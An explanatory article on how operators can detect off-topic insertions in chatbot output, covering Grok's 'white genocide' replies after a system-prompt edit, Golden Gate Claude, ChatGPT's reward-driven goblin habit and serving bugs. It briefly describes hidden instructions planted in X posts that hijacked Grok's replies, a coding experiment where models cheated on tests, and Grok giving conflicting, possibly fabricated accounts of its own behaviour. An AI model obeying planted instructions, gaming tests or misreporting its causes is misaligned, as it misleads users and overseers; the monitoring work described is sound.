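Many of Grok's replies began by answering the user's question. According to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025), someone asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then turned to "white genocide" and the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for player statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

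Other replies didn't address the post at all. DiResta recounts in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that Grok posted a lecture on South Africa under a video of a kitten playing with water droplets. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About "White Genocide"* that after a similar reply to another video, Grok apologised and confirmed that the video was about a pig. Correcting Grok didn't always help. Quartz reports that it apologised after the salary question, then returned to the subject of South Africa.

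The timeline below draws on Quartz, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Musk shares a post claiming that rows of white crosses stand for murdered white farmers. Grok tells users that they commemorate farmers of any race. | public posts |
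| 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Someone changes the system prompt of the bot on X. | xAI's statement |
| 14 May | Unrelated replies appear. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* journalist, documents them. | public posts |
| 14 May, a few hours later | The replies stop, and deletions begin. | public posts |
| 15 May, morning | Nearly all the replies are gone. | public posts |
| 15 May, night | xAI blames an unauthorised change to the prompt. | xAI's statement |

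Fortune (2025) wrote that users had noticed the pattern over "the last few days", but the other accounts place its start on the Wednesday.

### What rests on xAI's word

xAI's statement said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. The company later restored the earlier prompt. It gave a time for the change but none for the restoration, so outsiders can't check how closely the end of the replies followed it.

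xAI also didn't name the person responsible or publish the altered text. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* attributes the change to an employee, but Gizmodo points out that the statement avoids saying so. Gizmodo suspects Musk, whose post Grok had contradicted the day before, and acknowledges that it has no proof.

The explanation has some independent support. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, without regard for side effects, would edit the system prompt. xAI had also admitted to a similar edit in February, when an instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

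Grok's own explanations are much weaker evidence, partly because they conflict. In a reply to one user, the explanation was that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. In another reply, reported in Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025), it was that a fine-tuning update (extra training) had given the topic too much weight. A model can copy an instruction from its system prompt, but it has no comparable access to its training history, and it can fabricate either explanation.

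Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci posted what Grok had presented as the instruction's wording, for which Grok is the only source. As quoted in Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* (2025), she read it as telling Grok to accept the narrative as real when "responding to queries" in general. That would explain the HBO reply, because the system prompt accompanies every question and the instruction wasn't limited to questions about South Africa.

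### What xAI has published since

xAI promised three measures: publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code; preventing employees from changing a prompt without review; and setting up a monitoring team that works around the clock. xAI does maintain a public collection of prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok bot. It does not appear to have disclosed who made the May change or exactly what the altered prompt said.

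The collection hasn't always been complete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies for 16 hours, and xAI traced them to several lines of instructions. Willison found that the published history did not include one of those lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". He also noted that xAI updated the collection by hand.

Even a complete collection would not show other ways of steering the model. The Decoder reports that in April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI had removed the February instruction.

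### Why a consistency check can miss it

The same subject suddenly began appearing in answers to unrelated prompts and disappeared within hours. All the replies described above came from the account on X, and xAI's statement mentions only that bot's prompt. A reader can recognise this pattern without checking whether the text is true or whether it changes when someone repeats the question.

Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, can therefore miss the insertion. Suppose Grok answers the HBO question ten times. Every answer gives the same number of name changes, and some also contain an identical passage on South Africa. The longer answers entail the shorter ones but not the reverse, so the method sorts them into two groups:

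| Answers with the passage | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.69 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.33 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 |

The score is the same whether every answer contains the insertion or none does. It is high when half the answers contain it, but an operator might then conclude that Grok is unsure about HBO.

The real passages differed. The reply about the pitcher called the claim "highly debated", while another, quoted by Quartz, said that Grok had instructions to accept the claim as real. Ten real answers to one question might therefore have differed enough to raise the entropy.

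Fact-checking one sentence at a time can also miss an off-topic insertion. The reply about the pitcher said that some people argue white farmers face disproportionate violence, and that the campaign group AfriForum reports high murder rates. Both statements can be accurate reports of what people claim, even if the claims are misleading. Answer relevance, a metric that infers from an answer the question it seems to address, is more likely to flag such a reply. But it scores replies one at a time, so it can't show that they all bring up the same subject.

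### Counting recurrence

Recurrence across prompts is a rate:

*r* = *k*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of answers to prompts unrelated to a subject and *k* is the number of those answers that bring it up. The operator compares this rate with the rate in an earlier baseline period.

Suppose a subject that used to appear in 1 answer in 10,000 now appears in 30 of 100 answers to unrelated prompts. The rate has risen by a factor of 3,000. At the old rate, the chance of at least one mention in 100 answers is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 20,000. The operator could therefore set an alarm to go off at two mentions in 100 answers.

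A single mention in 10,000 answers gives only a rough baseline, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.6 in 10,000. Even at that rate, two or more mentions in 100 answers would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time.

Rarer insertions require more answers. The table shows how often an alarm set at two mentions would go off, assuming that the answers are independent:

| True rate | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
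|---|---|---|
| 30% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 26% |
| 0.01% (baseline) | 0.005% | 0.5% |

Counting only unrelated prompts matters because users can become more interested in a subject for ordinary reasons. The Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that week, so many users had reason to ask about the country. A count of all replies mentioning South Africa would have gone up even if Grok had worked normally.

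It can be hard to tell which prompts are unrelated to the inserted subject. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of prompts and Grok replies from March to May 2025. About 80% of the prompts were replies in existing threads, and some contained little more than "Is this true?" Such a prompt doesn't name its subject, so the operator also has to read the post it refers to.

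The actual rate on 14 May is hard to reconstruct. News reports collected striking replies rather than a random sample, and the deletions removed much of the record. Bobek and colleagues left out any pair whose prompt or reply they could no longer retrieve. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered over a million posts from threads involving Grok, but they warn that the platform may have removed the worst failures before collection. An operator can avoid this problem by keeping deleted replies in its own logs.

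An operator also has to find out which subject to count. Migliarini and colleagues used a program that sorts threads by content and found 1,112 topics. A similar program could sort individual passages from Grok's replies and flag topics whose share suddenly rises. Sorting whole threads would work less well, because one paragraph on South Africa might not move a long baseball thread into another topic.

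Watching more topics produces more false alarms. If all 1,112 topics had the baseline rate in the example, the chance that at least one would reach two mentions in 100 answers would be about 5%. When a topic does reach two mentions, the operator can repeat the test for it on new answers.

### A fixed set of neutral prompts

With fixed test prompts, an operator doesn't have to decide what counts as unrelated. The operator writes perhaps a hundred requests on everyday subjects, such as a bread recipe, a spreadsheet formula or the rules of chess, and saves the model's normal answers. After every change to the model or its system prompt, a program sends the same requests again and compares the new answers with the saved ones. Users' interests can't affect the result because the requests stay the same. News can still affect it if the model searches for current posts, but it should have little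 influence on a bread recipe.

The set of prompts should resemble real use. Several of the affected posts contained pictures or videos, and only 48.9% of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in English. A hundred different prompts are also more informative than ten prompts sent ten times each, because an insertion may appear only with some kinds of request.

xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process in the May incident, so testing only after approved changes would probably have missed it. The program should also test the live service on a schedule. If 30% of answers contained the insertion, twenty prompts would have a 99% chance of producing it at least twice.

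Neutral prompts, such as a request for a recipe, won't reveal every effect of a bad instruction. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, but xAI had not confirmed a connection at the time. To catch errors like this, an operator also needs to ask questions on sensitive subjects and compare the answers with reliable ones.

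### With and without the system prompt

Once the test prompts have revealed an insertion, they can also help find its cause. The operator runs them under several conditions and checks whether the subject still recurs:

| Cause | Current system prompt | Earlier system prompt | No system prompt | Current prompt, search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | yes | no | no | yes |
| Changed weights or activations | yes | yes | yes | yes |
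| Text found by search | yes | yes | yes | no |

Grok searches posts on X, and what it finds there can affect its replies. In February 2025, Willison described a trick in which someone posted hidden instructions along with an unusual keyword. When a user's question included the keyword, Grok replied with a haiku advertising an AI product.

The causes can also combine. A model may acquire a habit in training, as ChatGPT did with mentioning goblins, that shows up strongly only under a particular system prompt. Removing the prompt would then reduce the insertions without eliminating them, so the operator should compare how often they occur with and without it.

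The operator can find the responsible line by removing one line at a time and rerunning the test, a procedure called ablation. xAI reported using ablations after the July incident. The company identified three lines, including an instruction to reply "just like a human", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Willison had suspected different lines after reading the published prompt, which didn't include all the instructions in use.

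Removing one line at a time can mislead if either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour, because the remaining line still causes it. Adding each line separately to a clean prompt would reveal this. Removing lines also doesn't explain why the model was so easy to steer. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes on the July incident, objected that a small edit to the system prompt wouldn't push other models into such behaviour.

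Outsiders can't run this comparison on the @grok account because they can't remove its system prompt. They could give the published prompt to a Grok model that xAI offers to developers, but its outputs might differ from the account's if the published text is incomplete or the account uses other tools.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, a year before the Grok incident, the AI company Anthropic deliberately produced the same symptom without changing the system prompt. Its researchers had found a pattern of activations, which they call a feature, that appeared whenever Claude 3 Sonnet processed a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened this feature, the model began mentioning the bridge in most of its answers.

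Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

In a simple version of such steering, a program adds α*v* to the activations at each token, where *v* is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. With α at 0, the model behaves normally. The model receives no instruction about the bridge, and its weights stay the same.

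dlouapre tried to reproduce the effect with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the Eiffel Tower. The program used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, and dlouapre warns that getting the effect to work was harder than one might expect.

Golden Gate Claude's outputs looked much like Grok's. The Golden Gate Bridge came up in responses to unrelated prompts, but only in one special version of Claude, and the mentions stopped when Anthropic withdrew that version after 24 hours. Counting how often a subject recurs would detect both cases but wouldn't distinguish their causes. Removing the system prompt should distinguish them, because Claude's mentions of the bridge didn't depend on one.

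The style of the answers is a less reliable clue. Claude worked the bridge into its answer about the $10, while Grok usually answered the question and then changed the subject. But when a user asked Grok, in cruder words, whether we are doomed, Grok linked the question itself to "white genocide".

An edited prompt is a more likely cause of the Grok replies than feature steering. Editing a prompt requires only a few lines of text, whereas steering requires finding the right feature first, and xAI attributed the replies to an edited prompt. The sudden start and end of the replies don't prove that someone edited the prompt, since an operator can switch a feature on and off just as quickly.

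## ChatGPT and the goblins

From November 2025 to April 2026, successive versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The habit grew over several models and OpenAI traced it to training, whereas Grok suddenly began bringing up South Africa after a change to its system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, describes the investigation. Its figures come from the company's own traffic and training records, so outsiders can't check most of them.

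### One goblin at a time

Mother Jones (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". In an answer about cleaning an oven, the second phrase would seem odd at most. The answer would still be about ovens, it would contain no false claim to check, and one extra word would barely change its embedding. The pattern becomes visible only when someone counts the word across many answers to unrelated prompts.

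Standard evaluations didn't reveal the habit either, because they typically measure things like whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and a creature metaphor doesn't affect those results. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a falling evaluation score or a jump in a training metric and can be traced to a specific change.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%.

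OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It's hard to judge whether it should have, because the company published only relative changes. A 175% increase could mean a rise from 2 to 5.5 mentions per 10,000 answers, or from 200 to 550. In *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici criticises the lack of absolute rates and confidence intervals.

### Counting by user setting

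Creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI broke the count down by the personality users had chosen in ChatGPT. Each personality came with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, wise mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

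The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) = 26.7/0.342 ≈ 78,

so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. The share of responses with at least one goblin may differ by less, since one response can contain several.

OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across users. However, the ratio alone doesn't show why answers given with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins so often. The prompt asks for playful language, training may have strengthened the habit, and people who choose that personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

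### Comparing rewards for the same task

OpenAI then looked at training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs for a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the outputs with either word higher.

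Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks earn higher rewards than others. Suppose every story earns 0.9 and every tax answer earns 0.5, whether or not they mention goblins. If eight of ten stories and two of ten tax answers mention goblins, the outputs with goblins average 0.82 and the others average 0.58. Mentioning goblins seems to add 0.24 to the reward, although it makes no difference within either task.

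The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. It also doesn't prove that the word itself raised the reward. Playful answers may have scored higher for their general tone and also mentioned goblins more often. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in otherwise identical outputs and scoring both versions. Under either explanation, training on this reward would make mentions of goblins more common.

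### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, which left the goblins in other answers unexplained. It therefore tracked mention rates during training both with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion. Here is what that would look like with invented rates that differ by a factor of 78:

| Mentions per 100,000 answers | Before training | After training |
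|---|---|---|
| Without the Nerdy prompt | 1 | 3 |
| With the Nerdy prompt | 78 | 234 |

Both rates triple, so goblins become more common in ordinary answers too, though they remain 78 times as common under the Nerdy personality. Most users would still see very few of them.

OpenAI concludes that the evidence suggests the habit transferred from Nerdy training to other contexts. Another cause acting on both conditions, such as a second reward that also favoured mentions of creatures, could produce the same pattern. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

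### How a rewarded habit spreads

One way mentions of goblins can spread across system prompts is through the model's weights. The same weights produce answers under every prompt, so a change that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others.

The other route is through training data. Developers reuse model outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If the reward has made goblins more common, more of these examples mention them, and the next model learns to use the word before its own rewarded training starts. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round of rewarded training triples the rate. If the second round starts from a model that has imitated the first round's outputs, the rate reaches 9 in 1,000.

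OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the model overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when such a habit spreads to other system prompts. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that all mentioned a goblin, keeping the system prompt fixed, and then counted goblin mentions under other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was instead the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others.

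They propose that a habit spreads further if the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default. They measured closeness by comparing the model's average activations under each prompt with those under no added system prompt. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread less when the distance was greater (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

By this reasoning, a habit learned under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have stayed largely confined to it. A second experiment suggests why it might not have. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no added system prompt, then continued the same training under one of three other prompts:

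| Training | Goblins under the second prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then second prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Once goblins were part of a small model's general style, further training under one prompt made them more common under other prompts too. If ordinary fine-tuning data already contained some goblins when OpenAI began rewarding the Nerdy style, that could explain why goblins rose similarly with and without the Nerdy prompt. This is only an analogy, because the small models imitated answers that always contained a goblin, while OpenAI's models learned from rewards that tended to favour goblins.

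### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as other users did, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

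Employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. It forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the published prompt. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

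Such an instruction doesn't change the weights, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing. Arena, a website that evaluates models, doesn't add the instruction. It found that GPT-5.5 used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" more often than earlier models, especially outside its high-thinking mode, according to *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026).

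An instruction may also suppress a trained habit only partly. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, then told it in the system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the model without this training accepted none. The habit of mentioning goblins may be easier or harder to suppress.

Zhao and colleagues propose preventing the spread during training instead. They add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour when it has no system prompt:

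total loss = task loss + average of *D*(*f*₀ ‖ *f*).

Here *f*₀ stands for the original model's output probabilities without a system prompt and *f* for those of the model in training. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two match and grows as they move apart. They tested it on models trained under "You are a helpful assistant":

| Model | Penalty | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
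|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applies to any change, so the developer doesn't need to know which habit to prevent, but the penalty could also hold back improvements that the developer wants everywhere. In another reinforcement learning experiment, on coding, a similar penalty nearly eliminated cheating on the tests and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried it on a model of ChatGPT's size.

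### Finding a word nobody has thought of

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because a researcher had already noticed them. A developer can find an unknown habit by sending the same large set of prompts to the old and new versions of a model and comparing how many answers contain each word. Counting answers rather than occurrences prevents one long story about goblins from dominating the result.

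Ranking words by percentage change alone would put very rare words at the top, since a word that goes from one answer to three has risen by 200%. A better score also takes account of chance. If a rare word occurs in *a* answers from the old version and *b* from the new one, with equal numbers of answers from both, a simple score is

*z* = (*b* − *a*)/√(*a* + *b*).

If nothing has changed, *z* rarely goes beyond 2 in either direction for any one word. But among 50,000 words, about 2,300 would do so by chance. A cut-off of 4.9 reduces the risk of even one false alarm to about 5%. This table applies OpenAI's percentages to invented counts, with an invented row for "frog":

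| Word | Old version, per 100,000 answers | New version, per 100,000 answers | Change | *z* with 100,000 answers each | *z* with 1 million answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goblin | 20 | 55 | +175% | 4.0 | 12.8 |
| gremlin | 50 | 76 | +52% | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| frog | 40 | 44 | +10% | 0.4 | 1.4 |

At these rates, 100,000 answers from each version would not be enough to pick out either creature's name from the whole vocabulary, but a million would. The same calculation, adjusted for groups of different sizes, can compare users with different settings. It could have singled out "goblin" among users with the Nerdy setting even if nobody had suspected that word beforehand.

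Someone then has to read a sample of the answers. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, unlike those of "raccoon" or "pigeon". An answer about pond life should mention frogs, and someone planning a fantasy game may well want goblins. Counting only answers to prompts that don't concern animals or fantasy excludes many of these legitimate uses. A filter that deletes every training example with a creature word doesn't separate legitimate uses from off-topic ones, so it may also remove good answers about zoology.

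Comparing two versions of a model will miss a habit they share, but comparing models from different developers can reveal it. For example, *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that Google's Gemini named fictional characters "Aris Thorne" at a rate of up to 93%, while GPT models used "Elara Voss" at a rate of up to 23%. Like the stock phrases that Whisper writes for silent recordings, these names are easy to count once someone has identified them.

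Other habits don't involve a particular word. The forum essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed the goblin habit only because anyone can search for a single noun. It predicts that most habits that spread this way will be subtler, such as a preference for certain formatting or a change in how often a model uses its tools. Developers can also compare how often these habits occur in different versions, but they first have to decide what to measure. The essay also claims that such spread is probably much more common than the known cases suggest, which is plausible, but no measurements support it.

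### Why a quick test found almost nothing

Outsiders who tested the models for goblins often failed to find them. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum user describes sending short prompts to GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, ten times each. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. Asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned a goblin once in ten answers, and the newer models never did. The user took this as evidence that training from human feedback was not the cause, then conceded the point when OpenAI published its explanation.

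The test was poorly suited to detecting this habit. A one-word answer has no room for a metaphor, and all the runs used high reasoning effort, where Arena had found the increase less noticeable. Ten answers are also too few to detect a rare habit. If 1% of answers mentioned a goblin, a set of ten would contain none about 90% of the time.

The style a user asks for also seems to matter. A commenter whose settings asked for a wry sense of humour reported getting goblins in every other reply after praising one. Test prompts should therefore include long explanations, extended conversations and the personalities that users choose.

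### Where the first goblins came from

A reward can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally. OpenAI begins its account with playful outputs that happened to contain creature words, but doesn't explain why those words included goblins or how the Nerdy reward came to favour them. The company says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year, so it would have begun in spring 2025 or earlier.

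Several explanations circulated before OpenAI published its own. The writer Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. OpenAI found something similar, but it identified a reward signal and did not mention individual raters. In the online discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one participant pointed out that engineers already use "gremlins in the machine" as shorthand for a system that behaves unpredictably. The word could have come from engineers' slang and become more common because of the reward, but nobody has published a test of either explanation.

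Bogdanovici notes that OpenAI doesn't say how much each of the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data contributed to the effect, or how the mentions were distributed across kinds of task. Testing versions of the model saved before and after the Nerdy training, each with and without the prompt, would at least separate the prompt's effect from that of training.

There appears to be no published count of creature words for any model after GPT-5.5, so it is unclear how well the changes to training worked. Bogdanovici expects a model that stops mentioning goblins to develop some other stylistic marker. Counting creature words would miss such a replacement, but comparing the full vocabulary might find it.

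## Garbled answers caused by faults in serving the model

ChatGPT's goblins came from training, so the habit was part of the model's weights. A model with sound weights can still produce bad text if the hardware and software that run it, called the serving system, make a mistake. The result is often garbled text, in which words stop forming sentences or a character from another script appears in mid-sentence. (Repetition loops are garbled too, but they can occur without any serving fault.)

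A serving fault made ChatGPT give garbled answers on 20 February 2024. One answer, quoted in PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), includes "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth" and then switches to broken Spanish. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step that picks the numbers that represent tokens. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors, gave wrong results in certain hardware configurations. Seven minutes after its first public notice, OpenAI announced that it had found the problem, and ChatGPT was working normally within eight hours.

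### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic took much longer to find the faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025. It offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on three kinds of chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the main account of what went wrong, and outsiders can't check most of its figures.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
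|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Tokens that should be rare became probable | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | not published |
| The most probable token went missing | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; perhaps Opus 3, until 12 September, and Sonnet 4 | not published |

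Anthropic dates the start of the third fault to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

In the first fault, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed work across servers sent many more short requests to them, and the share of requests misrouted peaked two days later. Bedrock had the same fault, but it misrouted at most 0.18% of its Sonnet 4 requests.

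The second fault came from a wrong setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit the context. Users who wrote in English might see a Thai or Chinese word in the answer, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Removing improbable tokens before sampling can't prevent this, because the fault gives the wrong tokens a high probability.

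### How the best token disappeared

The third fault began with a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024, after noticing that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. This happened because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.4020. One operation rounds this to 0.4023, the nearest 16-bit value. Another keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4023, but it works in 32 bits, so it uses the unrounded 0.4020 and discards the top token.

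In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only about the least probable of them, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Losing the top token does the most damage when the model is nearly certain. Here are invented probabilities for the word after "The capital of France is":

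| Next token | Correct probability | Probability without the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.970 | 0 |
| the | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| Lyon | 0.006 | 0.20 |

If the top token had a probability of only 0.2, most draws would have picked another token anyway.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking served models, attributes the Thai and Chinese characters to the missing top token, but Anthropic lists them under the second fault. The two faults are easy to confuse because both make the model write tokens it would normally avoid.

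### Why the faults were hard to tell apart

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By the end of the month, three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing.

The first fault also affected users unevenly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a 0.8% misrouting rate can affect that many people, because someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice the requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users could get poor answers for a whole conversation.

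Anthropic's evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a stray character in the middle of a solution may not change the final answer. A small share of misrouted requests would also barely change an average score. If 0.8% of requests were sent to the wrong servers, and those servers answered 60% of benchmark questions correctly instead of 80%, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points.

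Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported. The third fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated factors, such as which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's public diagnosis changed during the investigation. A notice from 9 September, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), lists one fault affecting both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August. The postmortem describes two faults in that period, and Anthropic never managed to reproduce the postmortem's third fault on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), states in its 12 September entry that the problem affected Opus 3, while the postmortem says only that user reports were consistent with this.

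Investigating complaints doesn't always reveal a fault of this kind. When users said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, the team blamed several smaller problems and gradual changes in behaviour, and found no single large cause (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment. It has also developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and it planned to run quality checks continuously on the live service, where they could catch a routing error. It switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which is slightly less efficient.

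### Grok's word salad

Far less is known about the nonsense that Grok produced in August 2026. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) dates the first reports to 19 August. They concerned Grok Lite, a web version, and no similar reports came from Grok accounts on X. One user asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs starting "match it without and your they and two for planets". Others got "people stable stage right professional on steel". Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* reports an answer that opened with the single word "skin".

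The only explanation for Grok's gibberish was a message calling it a "rare temporary generation glitch" and advising users to start a new chat or regenerate the answer. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. The American Bazaar treats the message as a company statement, but Gizmodo points out that it came from the official Grok account, where a chatbot writes the replies. xAI's status page showed no incident, and TechCrunch reporters couldn't reproduce the failure. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) says that xAI has resolved the bug, but it is an AI-generated summary and gives no cause.

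A serving fault is therefore plausible here but unproven. A bad setting can also garble text. In a WordPress support thread, allanmartel describes answers from Grok 4.5 that began with several normal paragraphs and then filled with fragments of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Hebrew. The temperature was 1.2, and the problem apparently went away at 1.

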